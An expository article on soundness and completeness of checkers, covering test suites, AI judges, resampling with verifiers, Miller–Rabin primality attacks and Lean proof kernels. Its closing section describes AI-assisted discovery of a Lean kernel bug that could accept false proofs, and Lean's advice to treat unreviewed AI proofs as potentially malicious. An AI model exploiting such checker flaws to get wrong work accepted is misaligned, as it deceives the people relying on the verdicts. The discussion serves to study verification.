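# Soundness and Completeness of Checkers: Accepting Wrong Outputs and Rejecting Right Ones

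## What it means for a checker to be sound or complete

A checker is any procedure that takes a piece of work and accepts or rejects it. Examples include a program that verifies formal proofs, a set of software tests, a journal's referees and a panel of doctors. A checker is sound if it accepts only right work and complete if it accepts all right work. Together, these properties describe how far people can rely on its verdicts. Logicians first used the terms for systems of proof, and computer scientists later applied them to compilers and program analysis. The properties matter more now that AI systems write programs and proofs longer than anyone will read, because a checker's verdict is then often the main reason to believe the work is right.

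A checker can be both unsound and incomplete. SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark for AI models, gives a model a description of a change to an existing program and runs hidden tests on the code it writes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the tests require details that the task description leaves out, so they fail code that does what the description asks. Others check so little of the requested feature that a half-finished fix can pass.

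OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the first fault from an older benchmark of the same kind. The task concerns pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, and asks for a diagram generator that reads a program's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error before any test runs.

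### The definitions

That programmer's code is right if it meets the standard the work is meant to meet, whether or not the checker tests for it. Here the standard is that the diagrams show the annotations. Let R be the set of all work that meets the standard and A the set of all work that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if A lies inside R, so that all accepted work is right. It is complete if R lies inside A, so that all right work is accepted. If the checker is both sound and complete, A equals R. Each verdict falls into one of four cells.

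| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts | correct acceptance | false acceptance: a failure of soundness |
| The checker rejects | false rejection: a failure of completeness | correct rejection |

A checker is sound if it accepts only right outputs or, equivalently, if it rejects every wrong one. It is complete if it accepts every right output or, equivalently, if it rejects only wrong ones. A user can therefore trust a sound checker when it accepts and a complete checker when it rejects.

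Both definitions are strict, so one false acceptance among a billion verdicts makes a checker unsound. People who work with real checkers therefore usually ask about error rates, and the theory of interactive proofs lets each property fail with some small probability. Both definitions also depend on the standard used to judge outputs. The pylint tests are sound and complete if being right just means passing those tests. They make errors only when the standard is what the user wanted, and the difference between these two standards is the specification gap.

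Some checkers can also stop without a verdict, because they run out of time or memory or meet a construct they cannot process. This counts as a rejection when assessing completeness, since a correct output that gets no verdict is still outside A. In practice it is useful to distinguish the two, because someone who sees a time-out knows to try again with more time.

Neither property implies the other. A checker that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts wrong work, and a checker that accepts everything is complete, because it never rejects right work. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer has used this pair to explain the terms. Soundness or completeness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since each of these checkers has one of the properties but gives the same verdict on all work.

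The same reasoning applies to combinations of checkers. If a piece of work must pass two checkers, the pair is sound if at least one of them is sound, but complete only if both are complete. If passing either one is enough, the pair is complete if at least one is complete, but sound only if both are sound. Users of Lean, a language and program for writing proofs that a computer can check, follow the stricter rule. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, they run a proof through several independently written checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Under this rule, two unsound checkers make a sound pair if they never accept the same wrong output, but the pair rejects every right output that either checker rejects.

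### Three readings of completeness

A claim is often easier to check when its producer also supplies a certificate, which is supporting material for checking it. Mehlhorn gives an example in *Certifying Algorithms*. The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. A conventional program answers only yes or no, and the user has to believe it. A certifying program also supplies a colouring if the answer is yes, or an odd cycle if it is no. An odd cycle is a closed loop through an odd number of points, which can't be coloured this way with two colours. The user can check either answer without knowing how the program found it.

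When claims come with certificates, soundness still means that if the checker accepts a claim together with some certificate, the claim is right. Completeness can mean that the checker accepts every valid certificate, that every right claim has a certificate, or that somebody can find the certificate and write it down with a reasonable amount of work. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a checker can do well on one and badly on another.

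The Riemann hypothesis illustrates all of them. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The zeros at the negative even numbers are called trivial. The hypothesis, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, is that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. In this example, the claim is the hypothesis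 and the certificate is the Lean code.

A checker can fail to accept a valid proof, as Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and the current version of con-leche did so in a little over three. An older con-leche, bundled with a release of Lean, declined the proof because that version did not support one of its type definitions. On its default settings, lean4lean passed all but five of the proof's 175,187 compiled modules. Those five hit a limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it.

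Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, relative to set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantees only soundness, so a checker with the same guarantee can still reject a correct proof, even one that solves a famous mathematical problem.

Improving the checking program without changing its underlying logic cannot affect whether a certificate exists. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system with mechanically checkable rules that is strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic. Lean's logic is strong enough, so before November 2026 nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had no proof in Lean. Alpöge's code removed that doubt, but by Gödel's theorem other true claims have no certificate in Lean.

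A checker may also reject a true claim because nobody can yet produce the certificate it requires. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects accounts of what producing one took: months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, and an argument whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The exported proof unpacks to 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland advises anyone who wants to rerun the main comparison to have roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. The hypothesis was true all along, but a rule of accepting only claims that arrive with a Lean proof would have rejected it for 167 years, from 1859 until the proof was released. In this practical sense, a checker can become more complete without any change to its code, because the people and machines that write certificates get better.

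When a claim comes with a certificate, we must also specify whether the checker is judging the certificate or the claim. Torres reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared at about the same time as Alpöge's, and that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. If the problems are real, a referee is right to reject the draft even though the hypothesis is true, because a proof is correct only if its argument works. A referee who also rejected the hypothesis because of the draft would be making a false rejection.

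### One-sided checks

Many quick checks test a necessary condition, which all correct work satisfies but some wrong work does too. Schoolchildren used to learn one called casting out nines. To check that 317 × 248 = 78,616, you add the digits of each number repeatedly until a single digit is left. The factors give 2 and 5, whose product is 10, which reduces to 1. The digits of 78,616 also reduce to 1, so the answer passes. An answer of 78,626 reduces to 2, so it must be wrong. But 78,661, which swaps the last two digits of the correct answer, also reduces to 1 and passes.

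Casting out nines is complete but unsound. It accepts every correct result but also some wrong ones, so only a failure is conclusive. Such a check is one-sided, meaning that a user can rely on only one of its two verdicts.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this asymmetry in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They study training on verifiable rewards, a form of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker's verdict is the model's reward. They call a checker one-sided when the answers it rejects are very likely to be wrong, but the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is too large to ignore. They had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, write programs for two collections of coding problems and ran the programs against the published tests. Of the programs that passed, 20.7% were wrong on one collection and 64.5% on the other. All the programs that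 failed were wrong.

They then trained models only on the rejections, making failed answers less likely and giving no direct reward to those that passed. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 52.9% of problems within sixteen attempts, compared with 48.9% under a standard method that also rewards every passing answer.

Whether a check errs in only one direction has to be established for each check. Xu and colleagues infer the perfect record of the rejections, rather than observing it, from the premise that an output must pass the tests to be right. That premise holds for well-made tests. It fails for a test that requires a function called `get_annotation`, because code can be right without one, so that test's rejections shouldn't be trusted. When they used a language model to look for errors in mathematical answers, they had no such premise and had to measure how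 often its rejections were correct; 95.8% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

Other checks test a sufficient condition, which only right work meets, so a pass is reliable but a failure may not be. Formal proof is the leading example. If a sound checker accepts a proof, the claim is established, but failing to produce a proof doesn't show that the claim is false. The long wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, did not show that the hypothesis was false.

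A search for counterexamples can refute a general claim, but finding none does not prove it. For example, a single nontrivial zero off the critical line would refute the Riemann hypothesis, but no number of zeros found on the line could prove it, because there are infinitely many to check. A search for proofs can show that a claim is true, but failing to find a proof does not show that it is false. The two-colouring problem is unusual in having a short certificate for each answer.

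Refuting a claim can be hard too, because someone has to check the counterexample. In 1989 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, which are abstract algebraic models of shapes. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument implying that the theorem was false. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalls being sure until the autumn of 2013 that the original result was right. Simpson had not been able to say where the mistake in the published proof was, so other mathematicians could not easily tell whether the proof or the counterexample was wrong, and Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations. The Institute for Advanced Study's list of Voevodsky's *Publications* now includes a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false. For fifteen years Voevodsky had made both of the errors in the table, accepting a false theorem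 and rejecting its correct refutation.

### A clash of vocabulary

In logic, the object under test is a system of rules for deriving formulas. The system is sound if it proves only true formulas and complete if it proves all of them, where "true" needs the same care as "right" did above. Kurt Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems do not conflict, because they use different standards of truth. Under the completeness theorem, ordinary first-order logic can prove every formula that holds under every possible interpretation of its symbols. The incompleteness theorem is about statements that are true of the ordinary whole numbers.

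The word "sound" took on conflicting meanings when it moved into software. According to *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, compiler writers used it to mean that a compiler preserves what a program means. For tools that look for bugs, it came to mean that the tool finds every error of a certain class. Godefroid's *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, from the same 2005 workshop, applies the word to the bugs instead, calling a bug "sound" if it can really occur and "unsound" if it is a false alarm. A tool that warns about every line of every program is therefore sound in the sense of Xie and colleagues, even though most of the bugs it reports are unsound in Godefroid's sense.

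Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, gives the clearest way to resolve the confusion over these terms. He uses the logician's definition, in which an analysis is sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. But a tool that prints a list of warnings often doesn't state what it is claiming, so the user has to supply the claim. If the claim is "these are real bugs", the tool is a bug detector, and soundness means no false alarms. If the claim is "there are no other bugs", the tool is a verifier, and soundness means no missed bugs. According to the abstract of a talk Smaragdakis gave at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, the first usage is typical for analyses that run the program and the second for analyses that only read its code.

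The two usages swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete." As Smaragdakis puts it, a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. If a verifier is sound, every program it passes is free of bugs, so it warns about every program that has one. A bug detector that reports those warnings is complete because it flags every buggy program.

The meaning of "false positive" reverses in the same way, because a positive is whatever the tool is built to report. For Xu and colleagues, whose checkers pass or fail a model's answers, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker passed. For Xie and colleagues, a positive is a warning, so a false positive is a warning about correct code.

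| Kind of tool | A "positive" is | A "false positive" is | A "false negative" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies work, as in Xu and colleagues | an acceptance | a false acceptance | a false rejection |
| Reports bugs, as in Xie and colleagues | a warning | a false rejection | a false acceptance |

The claim that a tool has "few false positives" means different things in the two rows, so a reader needs to know which row applies before finding it reassuring. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity because they name the verdict itself.

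### Where familiar checkers fall

A proof kernel, the small program inside a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof, is close to sound because its builders try to prevent all false acceptances, even if that means tolerating false rejections. A test suite built only from necessary conditions would be complete and unsound, but real suites contain tests like pylint's and err in both directions. Peer review guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, and papers land in all four cells. The verdicts of expert panels do too, often on questions where nobody has a better standard than the panel's own opinion for deciding which cell a verdict belongs in.

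## Error rates: what an acceptance is worth

Most checkers in use make both kinds of error, so their users need to know how likely accepted work is to be right. That probability depends on three numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of submitted work that is right. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong work that the checker accepts, and the false-rejection rate, b, is the share of right work that it rejects. A sound checker has a = 0, and a complete one has b = 0.

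Suppose a checker with a = 5% and b = 10% receives 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, and only 1% of them are right. It accepts 90 of the 100 right attempts. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of its 585 acceptances, about 15%, are right. In general, the right work that the checker accepts makes up p(1 − b) of everything submitted, and the wrong work that it accepts makes up (1 − p)a. Therefore:

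Share of accepted work that is right = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

This share depends much more on a than on how often the checker rejects right work. If the checker stopped rejecting right work, it would accept 100 right attempts and 495 wrong ones, and the share would rise only to about 17%. If a fell to 0.5% instead, it would accept 90 right attempts and about 50 wrong ones, and the share would rise to about 65%. The original checker is good enough for easier work. When half of the submissions are right, about 95% of the ones it accepts are right.

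The odds that accepted work is right equal the odds before checking times (1 − b)/a. In the example this multiplier is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. Removing every false rejection raises the multiplier only from 18 to 20, whereas each halving of a doubles it. For 95% of accepted work to be right, the multiplier has to be 19 when half of the submissions are right and 1,881 when 1% are. Only a very small a can produce a multiplier that large, so a is decisive on hard problems. As a rule of thumb, when right work is rare, most acceptances are wrong unless a is smaller than p.

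The false-rejection rate matters more for how reliable a rejection is. On the hard problem, 9,405 of the checker's 9,415 rejections are correct. But if 99% of the submissions were right, the same checker would reject 990 right submissions and only 95 wrong ones, so about 91% of its rejections would be mistakes.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training AI models. One language model, judging answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At a base rate of 1%, the formula gives about 2% of the language model's acceptances as right, compared with 23% of AceMath's, even though AceMath rejects more than twice as many right answers.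 The comparison is rough because AceMath was tested on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting text, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

A checker's error rates also depend on the work it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without an answer key and accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones. It rejected 49% of the right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those on the easiest quarter. A user who measures a and b on one producer's work, or on easy problems, can therefore badly misjudge what an acceptance is worth on other work.

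### Generating until something passes

Generating attempts with an AI model takes little effort, so people often resample until a checker accepts one. On the hard problem above, the checker accepts each attempt with probability s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which is 5.85%. It accepts at least one of N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, which is 45% for ten attempts and 95% for fifty. But the accepted attempt is still right only 15% of the time, because later attempts come from the same mixture of right and wrong work as earlier ones.

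Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of ending up with a right answer is exactly the product of these two numbers. In the example, this chance is 7% after ten attempts and just under 15% after fifty, and it never passes 15.4%. The chance that at least one attempt is right reaches 63% after a hundred attempts and keeps rising towards 100%, but the checker can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones it also accepts.

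Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same limit in models that write programs. They used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the checker, and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, as the standard of correctness. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model and estimated its accuracy with unlimited attempts. Several weaker models would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o was on a single attempt. One wrong program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

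They also found that the share of accepted programs that were right fell as the number of attempts grew. This is consistent with the formula, which applies to one problem with a fixed base rate. Suppose half of a set of problems have a base rate of 50% and the other half 1%, with a and b as before. After one attempt at each problem, 86% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them are answers to the easier problems. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts an answer to every problem, and only 55% of the accepted answers are right. But resampling also raises the share of problems with a right accepted answer from 23% to 55%, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as four times as bad as a right one was good, stopping within five attempts was best for all four models they tested.

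Iyengar calculates false-positive rates differently from Stroebl and colleagues, so the two results can look inconsistent. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, and find that it is higher for weaker models on HumanEval. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, which is a, and finds that it is higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. In the hard example, Stroebl and colleagues' rate would be 85% and Iyengar's would be 5%.

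Both findings can be true because stronger models write correct programs more often. Suppose GPT-4o got 90% of its programs right and Vicuna-7B got 10% right, and the tests passed every correct program. About 97% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be correct, compared with 88% of Vicuna-7B's, even though GPT-4o's wrong programs pass twenty times as often.

### Making the checker stricter

Many checkers give a score, and the user accepts any work that scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers a but raises b, and the user needs more attempts before one passes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots 1 − b against a for every threshold.

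*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out the limit of this approach. The share of accepted answers that are right depends on the ratio (1 − b)/a. As the threshold rises, 1 − b and a usually both shrink towards zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve at a = 0. If that slope is m, the share approaches pm / (pm + 1 − p), however many attempts the user draws. With m = 18 and p = 1%, the limit is 15%, the same as before. The limit disappears if some right answers score higher than every wrong one, because a high enough threshold then removes all false acceptances and keeps some right answers. Drawing N attempts and keeping the one with the highest score leads to the same limit as N grows.

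Results from a few attempts do not show what accuracy will approach as attempts increase. A user with a small budget has to set a low threshold, so early gains depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the checker accepts almost everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that any results up to a given budget are compatible with one scoring rule whose accuracy eventually becomes perfect and another whose accuracy eventually falls to zero. In one of their experiments, a small model answered school mathematics problems and two larger models scored the answers. Accuracy was the same with either scorer after few attempts but differed clearly after more.

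These results assume that the producer makes every attempt in the same way. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider what happens when the producer learns from rejections. Their checker reads a chain of reasoning and points to the first faulty step. A model can replace that step and resubmit until the whole chain passes. By then the chain may be unlike those used to measure the checker's error rate, so a low average error rate does not guarantee that the final chain is correct.

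Balcan and colleagues propose the stronger goal that, on most problems, the checker accepts no faulty chain. The amount of training data this takes depends on how complete the checker must also be. If it only has to accept a short list of model solutions for each problem, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate checkers, which is about 14 for a million candidates. If it has to accept most of a large set of correct solutions, and the training data include only one random solution per problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates itself.

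### Repeating a random check

Unlike making more attempts, running more checks on the same attempt can lower *a*. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to decide whether a number is prime, works this way. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) explains the test and shows how its guarantee can fail.

To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd, and picks a random number x from 1 to n − 1. It finds the remainder when x^d is divided by n, then squares that remainder up to e − 1 times, taking the remainder again after each squaring. If n is prime, either the starting remainder is 1 or one of the remainders in the sequence is n − 1. This is because, when n is prime, x^(n − 1) always leaves remainder 1, and only 1 and n − 1 leave remainder 1 when squared. If neither condition holds, n must not be prime. A prime passes every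 round, so the test is complete.

The Miller–Rabin test is not sound, because some values of x let a composite number pass. For example, n = 65 is 5 × 13, and n − 1 = 64 = 2^6 × 1. With x = 2, repeated squaring modulo 65 gives the remainders 2, 4, 16, 61, 16 and 61. None of these is 1 or 64, so the test correctly rejects 65. With x = 8, the second remainder is 64, so 65 passes. Only six of the 64 possible values of x let 65 pass. For every odd composite number, the proportion of such values is at most a quarter, so a composite passes t independent random rounds with probability at most (1/4)^t.

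About one in 355 odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime. If one round accepts a quarter of composites, the maximum under the bound, then by the formula only about 1% of accepted numbers are prime. After ten rounds, a is below one in a million, and more than 99.9% of accepted numbers are prime. These are worst-case figures, since a randomly chosen composite usually passes far less often than the bound allows.

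The bound holds for every composite, including one an attacker has chosen, but only if the attacker can't predict x. An attacker who knows which values of x the program will use can look for a composite that passes with all of them. Albrecht and colleagues constructed such composites for widely used software. Cryptlib and several other libraries drew x from a fixed list of primes, and the researchers built composites that passed any number of rounds. GNU GMP started its random number generator from the same state every time, so x depended only on n. For GMP, they built a composite that always passed the library's recommended minimum of 15 rounds.

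OpenSSL had a different weakness. It ran fewer rounds of its primality test on larger numbers, because a large composite picked at random is very unlikely to pass even a few, but this doesn't hold for a composite chosen to pass. Albrecht and colleagues made composites that OpenSSL accepted with probability 1/16, although its documentation gave a failure rate below 2^−80. An attacker who can keep submitting such numbers needs sixteen tries on average. Some programs take primes from another party, and a disguised composite can let that party read encrypted messages. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, later designed a test whose guarantee covers all inputs, so the programmer doesn't need to know where a number came from.

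### Combining different checkers

A user can also run two different checkers on the same work. Suppose each has a = 5% and b = 10%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If both must accept, wrong work is accepted with probability 5% × 5% = 0.25%, but right work is accepted with probability 90% × 90% = 81%, so b rises to 19%. If one acceptance is enough, b falls to 10% × 10% = 1%, but a rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

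| Rule | a | b | Share of accepted work that is right, p = 1% | The same, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 10% | 15% | 95% |
| Both of two must accept | 0.25% | 19% | 77% | 99.7% |
| Either of two may accept | 9.75% | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| At least two of three must accept | 0.7% | 2.8% | 58% | 99.3% |

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the general form of this choice by modelling how organisations approve projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any member can approve it alone. If each of n independent members accepts a bad project with probability a and rejects a good one with probability b, a hierarchy accepts a share a^n of bad projects and (1 − b)^n of good ones. A polyarchy accepts 1 − (1 − a)^n of bad projects and 1 − b^n of good ones. Adding levels to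 a hierarchy therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and adding members to a polyarchy does the opposite.

Which arrangement is better depends on the base rate of good projects as well as the cost of each error. Suppose two members with the error rates above judge 10,000 projects. If 1% of the projects are good, a polyarchy accepts 18 more good projects and about 940 more bad ones than a hierarchy. If half are good, it accepts 900 more good projects and 475 more bad ones.

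Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which accept a project when enough members vote for it, and worked out the best committee size and level of consensus. Requiring two acceptances out of three lowers both error rates (last row of the table), but a user facing very hard problems would still do better to require two out of two. Sah (1991) compares such designs with the Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering, by which enough unreliable components can make a completely reliable system. He points out that complete reliability would take infinitely many components, and so cost an infinite amount.

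### Checkers that make the same mistakes

All these gains shrink if the checkers tend to err on the same work. Let ρ be the correlation between two checkers' false acceptances, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning that they always coincide. The probability that both accept wrong work is a² + ρa(1 − a). With a = 5% and ρ = 0.39, this is 2.1%, about eight times the figure for independent checkers. On the hard problem, if false rejections are equally correlated, requiring both checkers to accept raises the share of accepted work that is right from 15% to 29%, compared with 77% for independent checkers.

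The value 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how often AI judges make the same errors. Nine models from seven companies labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people on that pair. The value covers all errors on this one task, so it is only a rough guide to how correlated false acceptances alone would be.

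Kohli converts the average correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k judges. For nine judges this is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

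On the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. So the result isn't explained by ambiguous pairs, where a judge that disagrees with the human majority may not be plainly wrong. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. In each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

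Kohli tried other ways of counting the votes, but the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels to weight the votes. Gupta and Joshi note that another study got better results with a method that models the correlations directly, which beat a simple majority on most of its benchmarks, so it is still unclear how much counting methods can help.

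How much a panel adds also depends on the task. Iyengar compared a single verdict, from a judge picked at random out of eight AI judges, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and only from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. This slightly lowered (1 − b)/a, so an acceptance was worth no more than before. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking a majority cut the acceptance rate by a quarter for wrong answers and raised it by 7% for right ones. With 64 attempts per question, it increased the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

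## Proof kernels: nearly sound, and incomplete in several ways

A proof kernel achieves a very low false-acceptance rate without a panel of judges. It accepts a proof only if every step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

In Lean, a proof is an expression built from earlier results, and the kernel works out what the expression proves. Suppose the library contains a result h, that every number divisible by 4 is even, and a result k, that 12 is divisible by 4. To check the expression "h 12 k", the kernel looks up h and replaces its variable with 12, which gives "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even". It then looks up k and checks that it matches the condition. It does, so the expression proves that 12 is even. Finally, the kernel compares this conclusion with the theorem the author set out to prove. To check a long proof, the kernel repeats a few steps like these millions of times.

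A kernel can make a mistake even when it substitutes a value for a variable. For every number x there is a larger number y. But if the kernel replaces x with a variable also named y, it gets "there is a number y larger than y", which is false. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a proof checker called Peano Lab, works through an error of this kind. Peano Lab's rules for induction, for "every", for "some" and for reusing library theorems all use the same substitution routine, so a bug in that routine could let in false theorems through any of these rules.

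Programmers keep kernels small so that there are few places for such a slip. Whatever produces the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel checks the finished expression from scratch. In Lean, a large program called the elaborator turns what users type into complete expressions. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nobody is meant to trust the elaborator. He points out that an attacker could skip it and write the files that the kernel reads, so the kernel has to reject bad expressions on its own.

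### What a kernel fails to accept

A kernel can be incomplete because it rejects a valid proof, because a true statement has no proof, or because the proof would take too much work to write.

Accepting every valid proof is the easiest of these to achieve, since checking a finite proof against clear rules is mechanical. Lean's kernel falls slightly short. When it compares two expressions, it has to treat "3 × 4 is divisible by 4" and "12 is divisible by 4" as the same claim, because 3 × 4 computes to 12. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the checker lean4lean, proved that no algorithm can decide every case of this kind of equality in Lean's theory. The kernel therefore uses a procedure that sometimes fails to equate expressions that are equal in the theory.

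The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean, includes a case where the official kernel accepts that A equals B and that B equals C, but rejects that A equals C. An author can still get the theorem accepted by writing B into the proof, so that the kernel makes the two comparisons it can handle. The arena doesn't count such corner cases as errors. On the tests with a definite answer, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones.

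Gödel's theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof at all, so no amount of rewriting helps with them. A short argument that such statements exist starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose that a sound kernel had a certificate for every true statement of the form "program P never stops". Anyone could then decide whether P stops by running it while trying every possible certificate in order of length, because either P would stop or a certificate would turn up. This contradicts Turing's result, so some program must run forever without any certificate that proves it does. The argument applies to every sound checker that is a program. Adding the missing fact as a new axiom fixes one case, but the enlarged system still has true statements that it cannot prove.

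Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use the same idea to compare AI systems with people. They call a system accurate if it always answers correctly or abstains, and trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. A human-level system has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

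Their proof builds a program G that exposes a limit of a system A, which checks whether programs always stop. G takes as input a program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same input G received and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise G stops at once. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly found to always stop. But an accurate A can never return that verdict for G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that run, and G would have to return an output different from its own. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate therefore has a short proof that G always stops, even though A cannot reach that verdict.

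The person's advantage comes from the assumption. Someone with only a long record of good results from A has evidence that G always stops, but no proof. A second program allowed to assume A's accuracy could produce the same proof as the person. The definition of human-level is also strict, since a system fails it by missing a single problem. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all three properties together, and they distance their result from the older argument that Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond any machine. The result does describe Lean users fairly well, though. Anyone who trusts Lean to prove only true statements believes that Lean is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system like Lean can't prove its own consistency without a further assumption.

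For most mathematics, the practical limit has been the labour of writing certificates. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines, according to Thomas Hales, who led the project (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. At the Kepler project's pace, that many lines would have taken about 520 years of work. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because machine-written proofs can be wordy. The company Math Inc. cut one of its own from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

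As proofs become easier to write, rechecking them becomes the harder part. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard says he ran out of memory while compiling it and declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

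How often a kernel accepts wrong proofs depends on who writes them. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the user. It recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An honest author might work for years without meeting a bug that a determined search would find, and AI models became good at such searches in 2026.

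Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one, but only if a hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

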